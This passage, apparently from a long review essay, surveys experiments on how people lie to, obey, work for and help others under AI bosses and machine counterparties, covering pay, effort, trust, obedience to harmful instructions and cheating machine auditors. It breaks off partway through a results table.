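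Suppose the operator checks some claims, so that a liar faces a 25% chance of a fine of 8. This adds 2 to the expected cost of lying to the machine, bringing the total to 5, and the customer is honest again. The expected fine equals the image cost that disappeared with the clerk, so the same customers lie to the machine as would lie to a human without a fine. But the middle group is now honest because of the fine rather than concern for their image, and they would lie again if they learned that the checks had stopped.

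The calculation assumes that people know the odds. In Protte and Mir Djawadi's experiment, either a human or a machine could check a report and cut the payment for a false one. When participants knew the rules, about half lied in each case. When the rules were hidden, 47% told the biggest possible lie to the machine, compared with 21% to the human. With about 40 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but an operator probably shouldn't assume that keeping its checks secret will deter people. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) found that incentives help people overcome their bias against partners they take to be machines.

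The experiment by Cohn and colleagues, in which people cheated machines about three times as much as they cheated humans, also suggests that concern for image may play a part. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018), the write-up of the experiment, reports that the extra cheating consisted of claims of 8, 9 or 10 successes in ten coin tosses. Believable claims of 6 or 7 were about equally common with humans and machines. If people had just stopped caring about honesty, modest lies should have become more common too, unless all the modest liars had switched to bigger lies.

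### The missing victim

People may also treat a machine worse because they think it can't suffer. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) separates two things people look for in a mind. Agency is the ability to plan and act, and experience is the ability to feel, including pain, sadness and guilt. People could think a negotiating program has a lot of agency but no experience. They would expect it to bargain well, but they would feel no guilt about taking advantage of it.

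People may cooperate less with an AI because they expect it to be selfish, or because they feel less guilt about exploiting it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared these explanations. In its trust game, people expected about the same cooperation from AI and human partners. But after the partner had cooperated, 75% of people returned the favour to a human and only 34% to an AI. People also reported guilt about exploiting humans but not about exploiting the AI. *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had already reached the same conclusion about guilt.

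The social image and missing-victim arguments suggest different remedies. If people lie more to a machine because it won't think less of them, a notice that a supervisor reads every chat should reduce lying. If they lie more because a machine has no feelings to hurt, a notice that a small shopkeeper pays every claim should reduce it.

Both motives can operate at once. *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, by Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, found that people performed worse when working with robots than with other humans, especially when pay depended on the team's output. It attributed the result under team pay to a lack of altruism toward robots and a lack of social pressure from them. However, these robots were teammates, and a robot with power over pay might exert more pressure.

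The lack of a human victim probably explains selfishness toward machines better than it explains lying to them. Abeler and colleagues found almost a dozen experiments in which the liar's money came from another participant rather than from the researchers, and people behaved very similarly whichever of them paid. If it matters so little which human loses the money, replacing that human with a machine may not change lying much. But researchers are people too, so these experiments never removed the human victim entirely.

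### Does cheating a machine wrong anyone?

If a machine has no feelings, exploiting it may not be morally wrong. Karpus and colleagues accept that exploiting a cooperative AI that can't feel may often be rational. On this view, the behaviour in their experiment is no more corrupt than bluffing a poker program, and anyone who calls it corruption is assuming that machines deserve the same treatment as people.

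The objection holds for experiments in which nobody receives the machine's winnings. But a human owner often bears the loss. The traveller's lie about the suitcase takes $120 from the airline whether a clerk or a chatbot handles the claim, so if the traveller would lie only to the chatbot, the harm to the airline can't explain the difference.

People share more with a machine when they know that a person will receive its money. In a dictator game described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, they were willing to share almost twice as much as when they had no information about where the money would go. The published version of the study, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, had 1,198 participants. Without that information, people formed self-serving beliefs about the machine's payoffs. A customer's belief that nobody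 loses may therefore be partly an excuse.

The experiment by Dvorak and colleagues showed that knowing about the owner does not always remove the difference. People may also feel less sympathy for an owner than for another participant in an experiment. An airline's loss may fall on thousands of shareholders, or on other passengers through slightly higher fares, and a customer may care little about either.

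A different reply is that habits may carry over to people. Someone who spends the day lying to chatbots might get better at lying, or come to see it as a normal part of making a claim. If so, exploiting a machine could lead to wrongs against people even when no owner loses anything.

This reply works only if people's behavior toward machines carries over to how they treat other people. The lying example gives no reason to expect this, since the customer's conscience stays the same. People can also keep different activities apart. A boxer who hits a punchbag all day does not usually hit strangers. That separation may be harder to maintain when the machine speaks like a clerk and the customer tells it the same lie that would work on a clerk.

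### Objectification and the loss of cooperative norms

Workers may learn to objectify one another when a system treats them as numbers. If a warehouse screen ranks everyone by items packed per hour, a worker may come to think of a slow colleague as a low score rather than as someone with a bad back.

The ranking may also discourage helping simply because time spent with a colleague lowers the worker's own score. A researcher could separate these explanations by removing the ranking. If people start helping again, the incentive was probably responsible, and if they don't, their view of colleagues may have changed. Human managers use league tables too, so the AI boss should be compared with a human manager who publishes the same scores. But workers might help one another more under an AI boss if they come to see it as a common opponent.

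The closest support is about people who act through software. *How AI Will Change the Workplace* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2023) reports that teammates who deal with each other through virtual assistants become more transactional and self-interested, because they lose the emotional bonds and mutual criticism that normally restrain them. This doesn't show that workers under an AI boss learn to see colleagues as numbers.

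Jonker (2023) argues in *Automation, Alignment, and the Cooperative Interface* that work trains people for life in a democratic society. It brings them together with strangers who disagree with them and have different interests, and they learn to get along because they must. If automation removes these occasions for cooperating, people may lose the training, even if nobody ever mistreats a machine.

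Jonker uses the term "cooperative interface" for the norms, institutions and technology through which people cooperate. The technology can do what everyone wants of it and still weaken the norms. At a crossroads with four stop signs, drivers have to watch each other and take turns. Traffic lights remove that need, but give drivers less practice in being considerate. Similarly, an app that assigns unpopular shifts might do so fairly and efficiently, but take away a reason for colleagues to negotiate and owe each other favours.

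Jonker's main example is financial trading. Traders on the floor of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange used to deal face to face, and cared about their reputations and returning favours. On electronic exchanges they deal anonymously, often with algorithms, and Jonker describes a culture of conflict and secrecy, even inside trading firms. In government bond markets, which are less automated and where dealers still have fixed roles, traders have kept closer relationships. But the two kinds of market also differ in their rules and participants, so we can't conclude from the comparison that automation caused the change. Electronic exchanges also let many more people trade, which is a form of cooperation, though a shallower one.

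Jonker draws two conjectures from such cases. One is that automation replaces close relationships with impersonal ones, taking influence away from the people who used to broker deals. The other is that people come to treat each other more as they treat AI agents. For instance, people who get used to giving orders to assistants with female names and voices may expect more service from women. Jonker does not confirm either conjecture empirically. The second is the more direct claim of moral corruption, and it would need evidence of spillover, as the reply about habits does.

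### Predictions for bosses and counterparties

| Argument | With an AI boss | With an AI counterparty |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | More obedience than to a human, even to bad orders, where punishment is reliable | Little effect, unless walking away is costly |
| Hidden cost of control | Less effort if workers feel distrusted or restricted; less of a problem than with a human if distrust is what matters | Little effect, unless checks feel like accusations |
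| Social image | More false reports and less effort to impress, until a person is watching | More lies, especially suspicious ones, until a person is watching |
| Missing victim | Less goodwill toward the boss, but no change toward colleagues | More exploitation when it pays, but less when a person clearly bears the loss |
| Objectification and weaker norms | Less help for colleagues, even after the system has gone | Colder or more selfish dealings with people afterwards |

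## Experiments on AI bosses: pay, effort and trust

An operator that replaces a human manager with software may hope to pay workers less or monitor them more closely without losing their goodwill. Whether this works depends partly on whether workers resent a bad decision itself or the person who made it. If they mostly resent the person, an AI boss could impose worse terms than a human and meet less resistance. Workers would wrong nobody by accepting those terms, so most of the evidence on pay and effort concerns drift in the operator's favor, not moral corruption.

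### Lower pay in a Minecraft factory

For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) hired 382 people to work in a virtual factory built in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. The workers already played the game, so they had some idea of how good they were at it. They had ten minutes to make an iron pickaxe, which takes several steps and can be done in different ways. Each worker did this three times while a figure representing the manager watched. After each attempt, the manager rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively.

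The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager. The first was a human, another participant who had passed the training session early. The second was a rule-based AI, which scored how quickly workers advanced through the steps toward the pickaxe. The third was a decision-tree AI, which reached a rating through a series of simple tests it had learned from people's ratings of gameplay videos. The fourth was a human who saw the rule-based AI's recommendation before deciding. Both AIs were working programs, and workers knew whether their manager was a human or an AI.

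| Manager | Beginner (0 cents) | Intermediate (20 cents) | Advanced (50 cents) | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human advised by AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, but on average its workers considered their ratings as fair as workers under humans did and reported about the same motivation. The decision-tree AI paid about 60% less, and its workers considered their ratings less fair and reported less motivation.

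Before the first round, workers had also rated themselves. Under a human manager, those rated lower than they had rated themselves felt much less fairly treated than those rated the same or higher. These differences shrank by more than half under the rule-based AI, but did not clearly shrink under the humans who received the AI's advice. Dong and colleagues infer that people take a disappointing rating less personally when a machine gives it. Workers who felt fairly treated in one round also tended to be more motivated in the next, so an AI that causes less offence could pay less without demotivating anyone, which the researchers call "silent exploitation".

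### How far the factory supports this reading

The rule-based AI gave the beginner rating, which paid nothing, about half as often as human managers did, but its workers earned less because it almost never gave the top rating. Most workers (61%) had rated themselves as intermediate, which was also the AI's usual rating. Workers who got the rating they expected had little reason to resent either kind of manager. The study found that the AI rated workers above their own estimate less often than human managers did, but found no clear evidence that it rated them below it more often.

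This also makes the muted reaction to low ratings harder to interpret. When the rule-based AI disappointed a worker, it usually paid 20 cents instead of 50, whereas human managers were more likely to pay nothing. Workers may have minded the AI's low ratings less because the disappointments were milder, rather than because they came from a machine.

The source of the ratings and their harshness changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. A cleaner experiment would keep the ratings identical and vary only who gave them. The comparison between the two AIs has the same weakness, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Workers may have objected to the decision-tree AI because it paid 11 cents, or because its ratings made less sense to them.

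The finding that motivation held up under the rule-based AI is also uncertain, because the experiment failed to detect a difference but did not rule one out. The estimated effect was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.05. The estimate for the decision-tree AI, which the study counts as a real fall, was −0.14. That value lies well inside the rule-based AI's interval, so the rule-based AI could have reduced motivation just as much.

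The experiment measured motivation with four questions about whether workers enjoyed the task, put in effort, felt pressured and felt they had a choice. The game server also logged their movements, their mining and how long they took, but the conclusion about motivation is based on their answers, and someone can report plenty of effort and still work slowly.

The stakes were small as well. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, whatever their ratings. Over three rounds, working for the rule-based AI instead of a human cost the average worker 33 cents, or about 4% of total earnings. People may accept a loss that small but object to a 40% cut in their wages.

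Human managers had no reason to be strict, because they received 50 cents per round however they rated people. A supervisor with a budget to protect might have paid less. Nobody had designed the AIs to save money either. Both drew on human judgments, yet they were stricter than the human managers. Other AI systems may be too lenient. IZA@LISER Network's *AI as the evaluator* (2026) reports research by Rainer Michael Rilke and Dirk Sliwka in which language models, like people, were too nice in subjective reviews. The low pay therefore reflects how these two programs rated people, and an operator could presumably make an AI manager more or less generous.

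Even if all the findings hold, tolerating low pay is different from coming to prefer it. Nobody asked the workers what they would accept for another round. They couldn't look for a better manager, and they didn't know what human managers were paying. The factory results don't show that any worker's minimum acceptable pay fell, as the driver's did in the example of the two trips. The workers seem to have carried on much as before while the terms got worse, which is useful to an operator but could happen without any change in the workers.

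One planned experiment comes closer to measuring such a change. *The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* (2023) is a pre-registration, a research plan filed before data collection. Workers will be told that either an algorithm or a member of the personnel team gave them their task, then asked whether they want more tasks from the same source and at what wage. If they asked for less from the algorithm, that would be evidence that people accept worse terms from an AI boss. To show a preference shift, researchers would also have to find that these workers later asked for less from a human employer.

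### The same rule from a human or an algorithm

*Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) compared bosses another way, by keeping minimum output rules the same and changing only who imposed them. The experiment paired 244 workers, nearly all of them students, with 244 managers. In each of five rounds, a worker had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 on-screen sliders to their exact midpoints. Worker and manager each earned 12 points for every correct slider. In some rounds, however, the worker had to get at least 4, 13 or 26 sliders right, depending on the pair, to be paid at all. The manager earned points either way.

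In 115 pairs, the human manager decided before each round whether to impose the minimum. In the other 129, an algorithm decided for the manager. The algorithm was a random draw with even odds, but the workers knew only that an algorithm made the decision.

Workers did not do less when given a minimum, contrary to what the researchers expected and what Kosfeld and Falk had found. Over the five rounds, workers placed about 2.4 more sliders when a human imposed the minimum than when a human left them free, compared with an average of about 28. When the algorithm imposed it, they placed only about 0.2 more, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The height of the minimum made no clear difference, even though almost anyone could place four sliders.

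Human control therefore seems to have motivated people in a way that the algorithm's control did not. A worker may want to satisfy or impress a manager who has just asked for more, but have no one to impress when an algorithm applies the rule. This result fits the social image argument better than the hidden cost of control. However, the difference between the two effects was only borderline significant (p = 0.058), and neither kind of control had a detectable effect in the first round alone.

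Human managers also chose when to impose the minimum, whereas the algorithm imposed it at random. Rounds with and without human control may therefore have differed in other ways, for example if some managers controlled workers they expected to do well. Comparing output between the human and algorithm groups directly would not solve this, because the workers who would later face the algorithm already placed 1.7 more sliders on average in a practice round, before anyone had a manager.

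Workers said that human control demotivated them, yet they produced more under it. When asked afterwards, those with a human manager rated their motivation at an average of 3.4 out of 5 with a minimum and 4.0 without one. Those under the algorithm averaged 3.8 in both cases. If stated motivation and actual work can differ in the slider task, they could also have differed in the pickaxe case.

### Trust in the manager afterwards

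After the slider task, each pair played one trust game, with the worker as the sender. Workers sent 56 of their 100 points on average. Those who had faced a minimum in the first round, or more often overall, were more likely to send nothing. Among all workers, the amount sent did not clearly change.

The results support the claim that human control increases output and reduces trust, but not the claim that algorithmic control does neither. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling could not detect any difference in trust between workers controlled by a human and workers controlled by the algorithm. The finding that trust fell also depends on few people, since only 23 of the 240 workers in the analysis sent nothing.

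If trust did fall equally in both groups, workers in the algorithm group may have blamed their managers for a minimum that the managers had no say in imposing. An operator who used software to impose an unpopular rule would then fail to protect managers' relationships with their workers, and would get no extra output to make up for the lost trust.

A worker who sends nothing may just expect nothing back, so less trust in one manager is not moral corruption. It is also not a spillover onto other people, because each worker played with the same manager as before. To look for a spillover, the researchers would have had to pair workers with strangers.

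### Expectations about automatic bonuses

An AI boss may also affect effort because workers expect it to judge them differently. Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, studied this without using any AI. Strobel argues that automation often matters because somebody has to fix the rules in advance. As in Kosfeld and Falk's experiment, 254 workers chose how many of their 120 points to give up for a manager's benefit, but here those who gave up enough received a bonus of another 120 points. In the ordinary process, the manager decided how much was enough after seeing what the worker had given, while in the "automated" process the manager had to set the threshold beforehand.

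Workers gave up about 62 points on average in the ordinary process and 51 in the automated one. More than half gave the same amount in both, so the gap came from a minority. About as many workers called the automated process fair (81%) as the ordinary one (84%). But they expected the automated process's threshold to be about 11 points lower, almost exactly the drop in what they gave.

They were wrong about this, since managers set similar thresholds in both processes. Strobel suggests that workers hoped managers would make up for the rigid process by asking for less. If so, the cause was a mistaken belief, and telling workers the real threshold should remove most of the difference. But workers reported their expectations after choosing how much to give, so they may have reported expectations that justified their choice.

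### Volunteers with an AI grader

In a larger experiment, *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 volunteers to write messages encouraging people to donate to a food bank. Some volunteers knew that a group of people would grade their message, and others knew that an AI would. The AI was GPT-4, an OpenAI model far behind today's. Separately, the researchers offered some volunteers one cent for each point of their grade out of 100, plus $10 for writing one of the 20 best messages. Many others earned nothing extra for working hard.

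The volunteers did not know that the researchers were timing them. Those with human graders and no performance pay spent an average of 294 seconds on the message. Performance pay added about 42 seconds under human graders. Among volunteers with performance pay, those graded by the AI spent about 23 seconds less than those graded by humans, a borderline result. Without performance pay, the difference was only 7 seconds and could easily be due to chance.

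The effects behind these small averages varied with participants' commitment to the cause, a difference the researchers had planned to look for. They measured commitment before the task by asking how much priority the government should give to food shortages. Among the less committed half, AI grading reduced writing time by 36 seconds without performance pay and by 40 seconds with it, a drop of 11–14%. The more committed half showed no detectable change.

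Part of the reason may be that people doubted the AI's judgment. Suppose one more minute of work would improve a message by 4 points. A grader who notices the whole improvement adds 4 cents to the volunteer's pay, while one who notices only half adds 2. Someone who thinks the AI is a poor judge then has less reason to spend the extra minute. Volunteers rated the AI as considerably worse than humans at identifying effective messages. When Abel and colleagues controlled for this, the effect among less committed volunteers without performance pay shrank from 41 seconds to 31.

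That leaves about three-quarters of the effect unexplained. Money can't be the main explanation either, since the drop was almost as large among volunteers whose grades earned them no money. They may have wanted the charity to use their message and doubted that the AI would pick it. Or they may have found it discouraging to write an emotional appeal for a machine.

The researchers also tried to make the AI more acceptable by telling one group, truthfully, that it would judge how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable each message was. These volunteers came to expect the AI to reward emotional language, but they didn't rate it as fairer or more effective, and they didn't work any longer.

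Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing moral corruption, because some volunteers who had agreed to help a food bank helped it less when an AI would be grading them. But the change was small, and writing for a minute less doesn't necessarily do a charity much harm. When less committed volunteers had no performance pay, human raters scored the messages they wrote for the AI about 3.5 points lower out of 100. Volunteers could also donate part of their bonus to the charity, and those with an AI grader gave 4.5–6% less, but this difference too could be chance. The lost effort hurts the operator, so it counts against drift.

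About a week later, volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median, and could then write a campaign slogan for no pay. Volunteers with no performance pay who had received a low score from the AI spent about 13 seconds, or 20%, less on the slogan than those who had received a low score from humans, though this estimate is imprecise. Even volunteers who received a high score from the AI considered it less fair and less effective than volunteers with a high score from humans considered their graders.

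### Muted anger and muted gratitude

In *An Experimental Test of Algorithmic Dismissals*, Corgnet (2023) had either a human or an algorithm decide which of two workers to dismiss. According to Strobel's summary, the algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker, while human managers were free to choose. In one version, one of the workers had a handicap, and a human manager could disregard output and reward that worker's effort.

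Workers tended to react more negatively when a human dismissed them than when the algorithm did. The workers who stayed generally performed better if a human had chosen to keep them, although this difference was not statistically significant for most of the tasks. An operator who automates dismissals might therefore provoke less anger but also get less gratitude.

In the Minecraft factory, too, workers under the rule-based AI minded disappointing ratings less, but pleasant surprises also did less to make them feel fairly treated. Abel and colleagues cite a study by Margalit and Raviv in which positive feedback motivated people less when it came from AI managers than when it came from humans. This may be because people read less intention into what a machine does, so they feel less grateful when it treats them well and less offended when it treats them badly.

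On this account, an AI boss is most useful to an operator who plans to treat workers badly. An operator who relies on praise, trust and small kindnesses would lose some of their benefit by automating them. That might tempt operators to automate the unpleasant parts of management first, though none of these experiments studied how operators choose what to automate.

The slider experiment only partly fits this account. Workers rated human control as less benevolent than the algorithm's control. When the minimum was 13 sliders, the middle level, they also considered a human's decision to leave them free kinder than the algorithm's. But they worked harder under human control, so people can dislike what a manager does and still respond as the manager wants.

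### What people say about AI managers and how they work for them

Surveys and experiments can give very different impressions of how people respond to AI managers. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), describes an online field experiment in which people worked equally well for AI and human managers, although survey respondents disapproved of AI managers.

The food bank experiment shows a similar gap between what people say and what they do. Abel and colleagues asked the people who graded the messages whether they would donate to an organisation that used AI to identify effective messages. About 30% said they would be less likely to donate, and fewer than 3% said more likely. The most common complaint was that using AI seemed inauthentic. The volunteers who had an AI grader cut their donations by only about 5%, if at all. The survey answers sound far more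 alarming than the donations, but the two may be consistent. They came from different groups of people, and if 30% of donors each gave a fifth less, total donations would fall by just 6%.

In Strobel's experiment, by contrast, workers called the two processes almost equally fair but then gave less under one of them. Measuring only attitudes can therefore miss a change in behaviour as well as exaggerate one.

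The gap may arise because survey respondents are thinking about AI managers throughout the economy, including job losses and errors that nobody will correct, while workers are thinking about the task they have to finish. Workers also have good reasons, such as pay, to keep working under a boss they disapprove of. Equal output therefore doesn't show that people have come to approve of AI managers, and disapproval in a survey is a poor guide to how much work they will do for one.

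### Why the results disagree

The experiments differed in how much contact people had with an actual AI. A working program rated the Minecraft workers, who then kept working for it. The food bank volunteers also had a real AI grader, but they wrote their first message before it had graded anything, so their effort could reflect only what they expected of it. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling used a random draw, and Strobel used no machine at all. Dong and colleagues argue that people can find the idea of an AI more off-putting than dealing with one. That could explain why their workers stayed motivated while some of the volunteers did not, though the volunteers' opinion of the AI hardly improved after it gave them feedback.

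The kind of work probably matters more. A program can easily record someone's progress toward making a pickaxe, but judging whether an appeal for donations is moving takes taste. Strobel describes a study by Lee in which people considered algorithms' decisions as fair as humans' in mechanical tasks, but less fair in tasks that required subjective judgment. By this reasoning, drivers and warehouse workers might accept an AI boss more readily than teachers or designers.

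Among less committed volunteers, AI grading had about the same effect whether or not Abel and colleagues offered them performance pay. This is some evidence against another possible explanation, that volunteers can put in less effort without losing money, though the payments were small and nobody could lose a job. Commitment to the cause made more difference than pay did, but the Minecraft experiment had no comparable measure of commitment.

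The number of rounds could affect the results in either direction. Strobel's workers made a single decision based on a mistaken guess about the threshold. With a second round, many would have learned the real threshold and might have given more. But resentment may take weeks to build up, and the Minecraft workers finished in 40 minutes. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found an effect of human control over five rounds but not in the first. The effect may have taken time to develop, or five rounds may just have supplied more data.

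The Minecraft factory also lacked conditions that normally make it easier to resist low pay. Dong and colleagues did not let workers talk to one another, so nobody could compare pay or organise a protest. A worker content with 20 cents from the AI might have felt differently on learning that a human manager was paying someone else 50 cents for the same pickaxe.

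## Experiments on AI bosses: helping, obedience and cheating

The Minecraft workers could not talk to one another, and the slider task gave nobody a chance to lie. To learn whether an AI boss makes people treat others worse or break more rules, researchers have to give them a chance to help a colleague, harm a stranger or make a false report. The results so far depend a good deal on which of these the experiment tests.

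### Helping colleagues

Granulo and Caprioli (2024), in *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*, report five preregistered studies with 3,153 people. They found that people are less motivated to help others when algorithms rather than humans carry out management tasks. They attribute this to people objectifying others more under an algorithm.

The research began with a survey of workers in transport, distribution and logistics, where algorithmic management is common. According to the research team's article, *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM School of Management, 2024), workers managed by algorithms were less inclined to help or support colleagues. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for organisation size, job and management satisfaction, gender and income.

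However, the survey did not randomly assign workers to managers. A parcel driver who works alone has few colleagues to help, and is also more likely than a depot clerk to work under an app. The survey gives some reason to worry about this, because the effect was weaker among workers who had regular contact with each other. The researchers take this to mean that contact keeps people kind under an algorithm, but it could also mean that isolation caused part of the difference in helping.

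A field experiment avoids this problem. The researchers paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. They randomly assigned an algorithm or a person to guide and evaluate each worker. They then asked the workers to advise others on writing a good slogan. Those managed by the algorithm offered roughly 20% less advice, and their advice was worse. The slogans were about equally good in both groups.

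This is the strongest of the results because it measures what people did, and random assignment rules out selection. But the missing advice may not reflect indifference to other workers. Workers who received comments from a person may have learned more about slogans than those who received them from an algorithm, and so had more to pass on. Giving advice may also have looked like a favour to the company as much as to other workers, and people who disliked being managed by an algorithm may not have wanted to help the company. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the workers to help a stranger with something unrelated to slogans.

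In another experiment, participants read about a workplace instead of working in one. The manager either evaluated workers' performance or planned their schedules, alone or with the help of an algorithm. The algorithm reduced participants' motivation to help others only when the manager used it for evaluation. This result is based on what people said about an imagined job, so it is weaker evidence than the advice.

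It does fit the idea of objectification, since an evaluation, unlike a timetable, turns a person into a score. But someone who expects an algorithm to count only individual output also has a selfish reason not to help, as with the warehouse ranking. TUM School of Management reports that the loss of motivation persisted when human managers evaluated workers with an algorithm's help, so keeping a manager involved may not solve the problem.

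If workers do help each other less because they have stopped seeing each other as people, that is moral corruption in the sense of growing indifference, not a drift toward what the operator wants, since the operator presumably wants experienced workers to help new ones. Abel and colleagues found a comparable loss of effort among the less committed food bank volunteers. Both effects are modest and hurt the operator.

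### Following a harmful instruction

An AI boss could do more damage by ordering people to harm someone than by making them less helpful. In four online experiments published in 2023, with a total of 1,701 participants, a human or AI supervisor instructed people to discriminate against a single parent.

In the first experiment, participants played a personnel officer at a company that needed to cut salaries. They proposed a cut of between $0 and $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a personal assistant who earned $38,500 and had a two-year-old child. Their supervisor replied that single parents are absent more often, so the cut should be $4,151. Participants then made a final decision. Some had a human supervisor called Alex Davie, and others had an AI program called CompNet. A separate group of 151 people had rated the supervisor's instruction as clearly immoral.

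The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the instruction:

adherence = (final cut − first cut) / (instructed cut − first cut).

A score of 0 means the person ignored the supervisor, and 1 means they obeyed completely. The average was 0.31 with the human supervisor and 0.24 with the AI. At those averages, someone who had first proposed $1,000 would raise the cut to about $1,980 for Alex Davie and to about $1,760 for CompNet.

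The same gap appeared in the other experiments. In the second, an AI with a human-sounding voice and a supposed ability to feel emotions got no more obedience than a robotic one (0.27 each, against 0.37 for a human). In the third, a human supervisor described as empathetic and good at planning scored 0.42, but one described as poor at both scored 0.26, about the same as the AI. The researchers concluded that people follow unethical instructions less when they think the supervisor has little mind. The third experiment supports this, but the second does not, because participants thought the emotional AI had more of a mind than the robotic one and still obeyed it no more.

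In an exploratory analysis of the first experiment, the gap between human and AI was larger among people who said they generally obey their superiors without question. Their obedience seems to depend on the superior being human, not just on the superior's position.

In the fourth experiment, participants recommended a bonus of up to 100 cents for a partner they believed was a real single parent taking part in the same study. The human or AI supervisor told them to recommend 8 cents, saying that parents of young children are tired and distracted. Adherence was 0.40 with the human supervisor and 0.29 with the AI. The researchers had invented the partner's profile, and nobody lost any money.

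These experiments consistently found less obedience to the AI, but they partly measured persuasion. In the fourth experiment, participants could earn up to 20 cents more by correctly predicting their partner's performance, so someone who cut the bonus may have believed the supervisor's forecast and hoped to profit from it. Participants may also have assumed that Alex Davie had met Jamie and knew something a program could not. Because every supervisor gave a discriminatory instruction, the experiments can't show whether people specifically resist immoral instructions from an AI or just pay less attention to anything an AI tells them.

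### A robot in charge of the experiment

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many people would give a stranger what they thought were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated a milder form of the procedure with either a professor or a humanoid robot giving the orders. Participants had to press a button each time a "student" in the next room made a mistake, and each button supposedly gave a stronger shock than the last. The student was an actor and received no shocks. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, current rules for such research limit the supposed shock to 150 volts, which allows only ten buttons.

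In each group of 20 people, 18 pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

A robot can evidently get people to do something they believe is hurting another person. The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether people obey a robot as readily as a human. With 20 people in each group, a real difference of 15 percentage points could easily go unnoticed, and when nearly everyone obeys, one authority can't do much better than another. The robot also had the authority of a university laboratory. Participants may have been obeying the scientists who set up the experiment, trusting them not to let anyone come to harm.

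Obedience to human and robot supervisors differs more when the task is boring. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), participants changed the extensions of computer files, one after another, under a human or a humanoid robot. When they paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to continue. Among those supervised by the human, 75% obeyed, compared with 63% of those supervised by the robot. The gap was much wider in an earlier version of the task at the University of Manitoba, where 86% obeyed a human and 46% obeyed a small humanoid robot.

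People also worked less well for the robot. They changed 224 files on average, compared with 355 for the human, according to SWPS University, which hosted the experiment. They averaged 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human. A few very slow workers probably account for much of that difference, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take about five hours. The file task harms nobody, so disobeying the robot was morally no better or worse than disobeying the human. The result shows only that a robot is less able to keep people working when they want to stop.

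### Can an AI boss force people to do wrong?

None of these experiments found more wrongdoing under a machine than under a human. People followed the discriminatory instructions less when an AI gave them, and pressed the shock buttons as often for a robot as for a human. It therefore seems unlikely that people find a machine's authority especially hard to resist.

These experiments test whether people obey a machine that can't punish them, but they hardly test the argument from coercion, which is that a machine with power over someone's income can force that person to do wrong. In the example of the courier told to leave medicine on a doorstep, the courier obeys the app because it reliably punishes refusal, whereas a human dispatcher might relent. CompNet could not punish anyone. Participants read that their supervisor would decide on their promotions, but both the job and the promotions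 were imaginary. The robots could only repeat their requests.

A better test would give the human and AI supervisors the same power to withhold real pay from people who refuse a harmful instruction. It would also let some participants object and leave the human supervisor free to change the order. If people then obeyed the AI more than the human, coercion would be the likely reason. If they still obeyed the AI less, that would seriously weaken Ashton and Franklin's argument about AI bosses.

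Lower obedience per person also doesn't guarantee less harm. The AI supervisors still moved people about a quarter of the way toward an instruction that most would call immoral, and a program can give such an instruction to every personnel officer in a large company at once, while a human manager can give it to perhaps a dozen subordinates.

### Lying to a human or a machine auditor

A worker can also cheat an AI boss, for instance by claiming hours not worked or deliveries not made. Many bosses check such claims and cut the pay of people they catch. Protte and Mir Djawadi recreated this situation with 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany, using a simple algorithm that followed fixed rules rather than an AI system.

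Each student privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One student in each session then won a prize of €15 times the reported number, subject to a check, while the others received €7.50. The students did not know that 95 of the 100 cards were 2s. Because almost everyone drew a 2, the researchers could identify individual liars, which is impossible with an ordinary private die roll. A winner who honestly reported a 2 got €30, and one who reported a 6 could get €90.

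The check had two stages. A report of r had an r-in-10 chance of being examined, so higher claims attracted more scrutiny. If the card showed a lower number, a, a further draw decided whether to punish the lie, with a chance of (r − a)/r. Multiplying the two gives the overall chance of punishment:

(r/10) × (r − a)/r = (r − a)/10.

Each point of exaggeration added 10 percentage points to the risk of punishment. A punished winner received only €7.50 times the true number, or €15 for someone whose true number was 2.

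For that person, the average prize would be €30 for reporting a 2, €42 for a 3, €51 for a 4, €57 for a 5 and €60 for a 6. The biggest lie paid best on average, but going from 5 to 6 added only €3 and raised the risk of punishment from 30% to 40%, so a cautious liar who knew the rules had a good reason to stop at 4 or 5.

In some sessions the experimenter carried out the check by drawing numbered balls from urns, and in others a computer made equivalent draws. Some students knew the full rules, while others knew only that a human, or a machine, would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the prize.

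| Auditor and rules | Honest | Lied, but not fully | Told the biggest lie | Average exaggeration, including honest people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, clear rules | 52% | 35% | 13% | 1.1 points |
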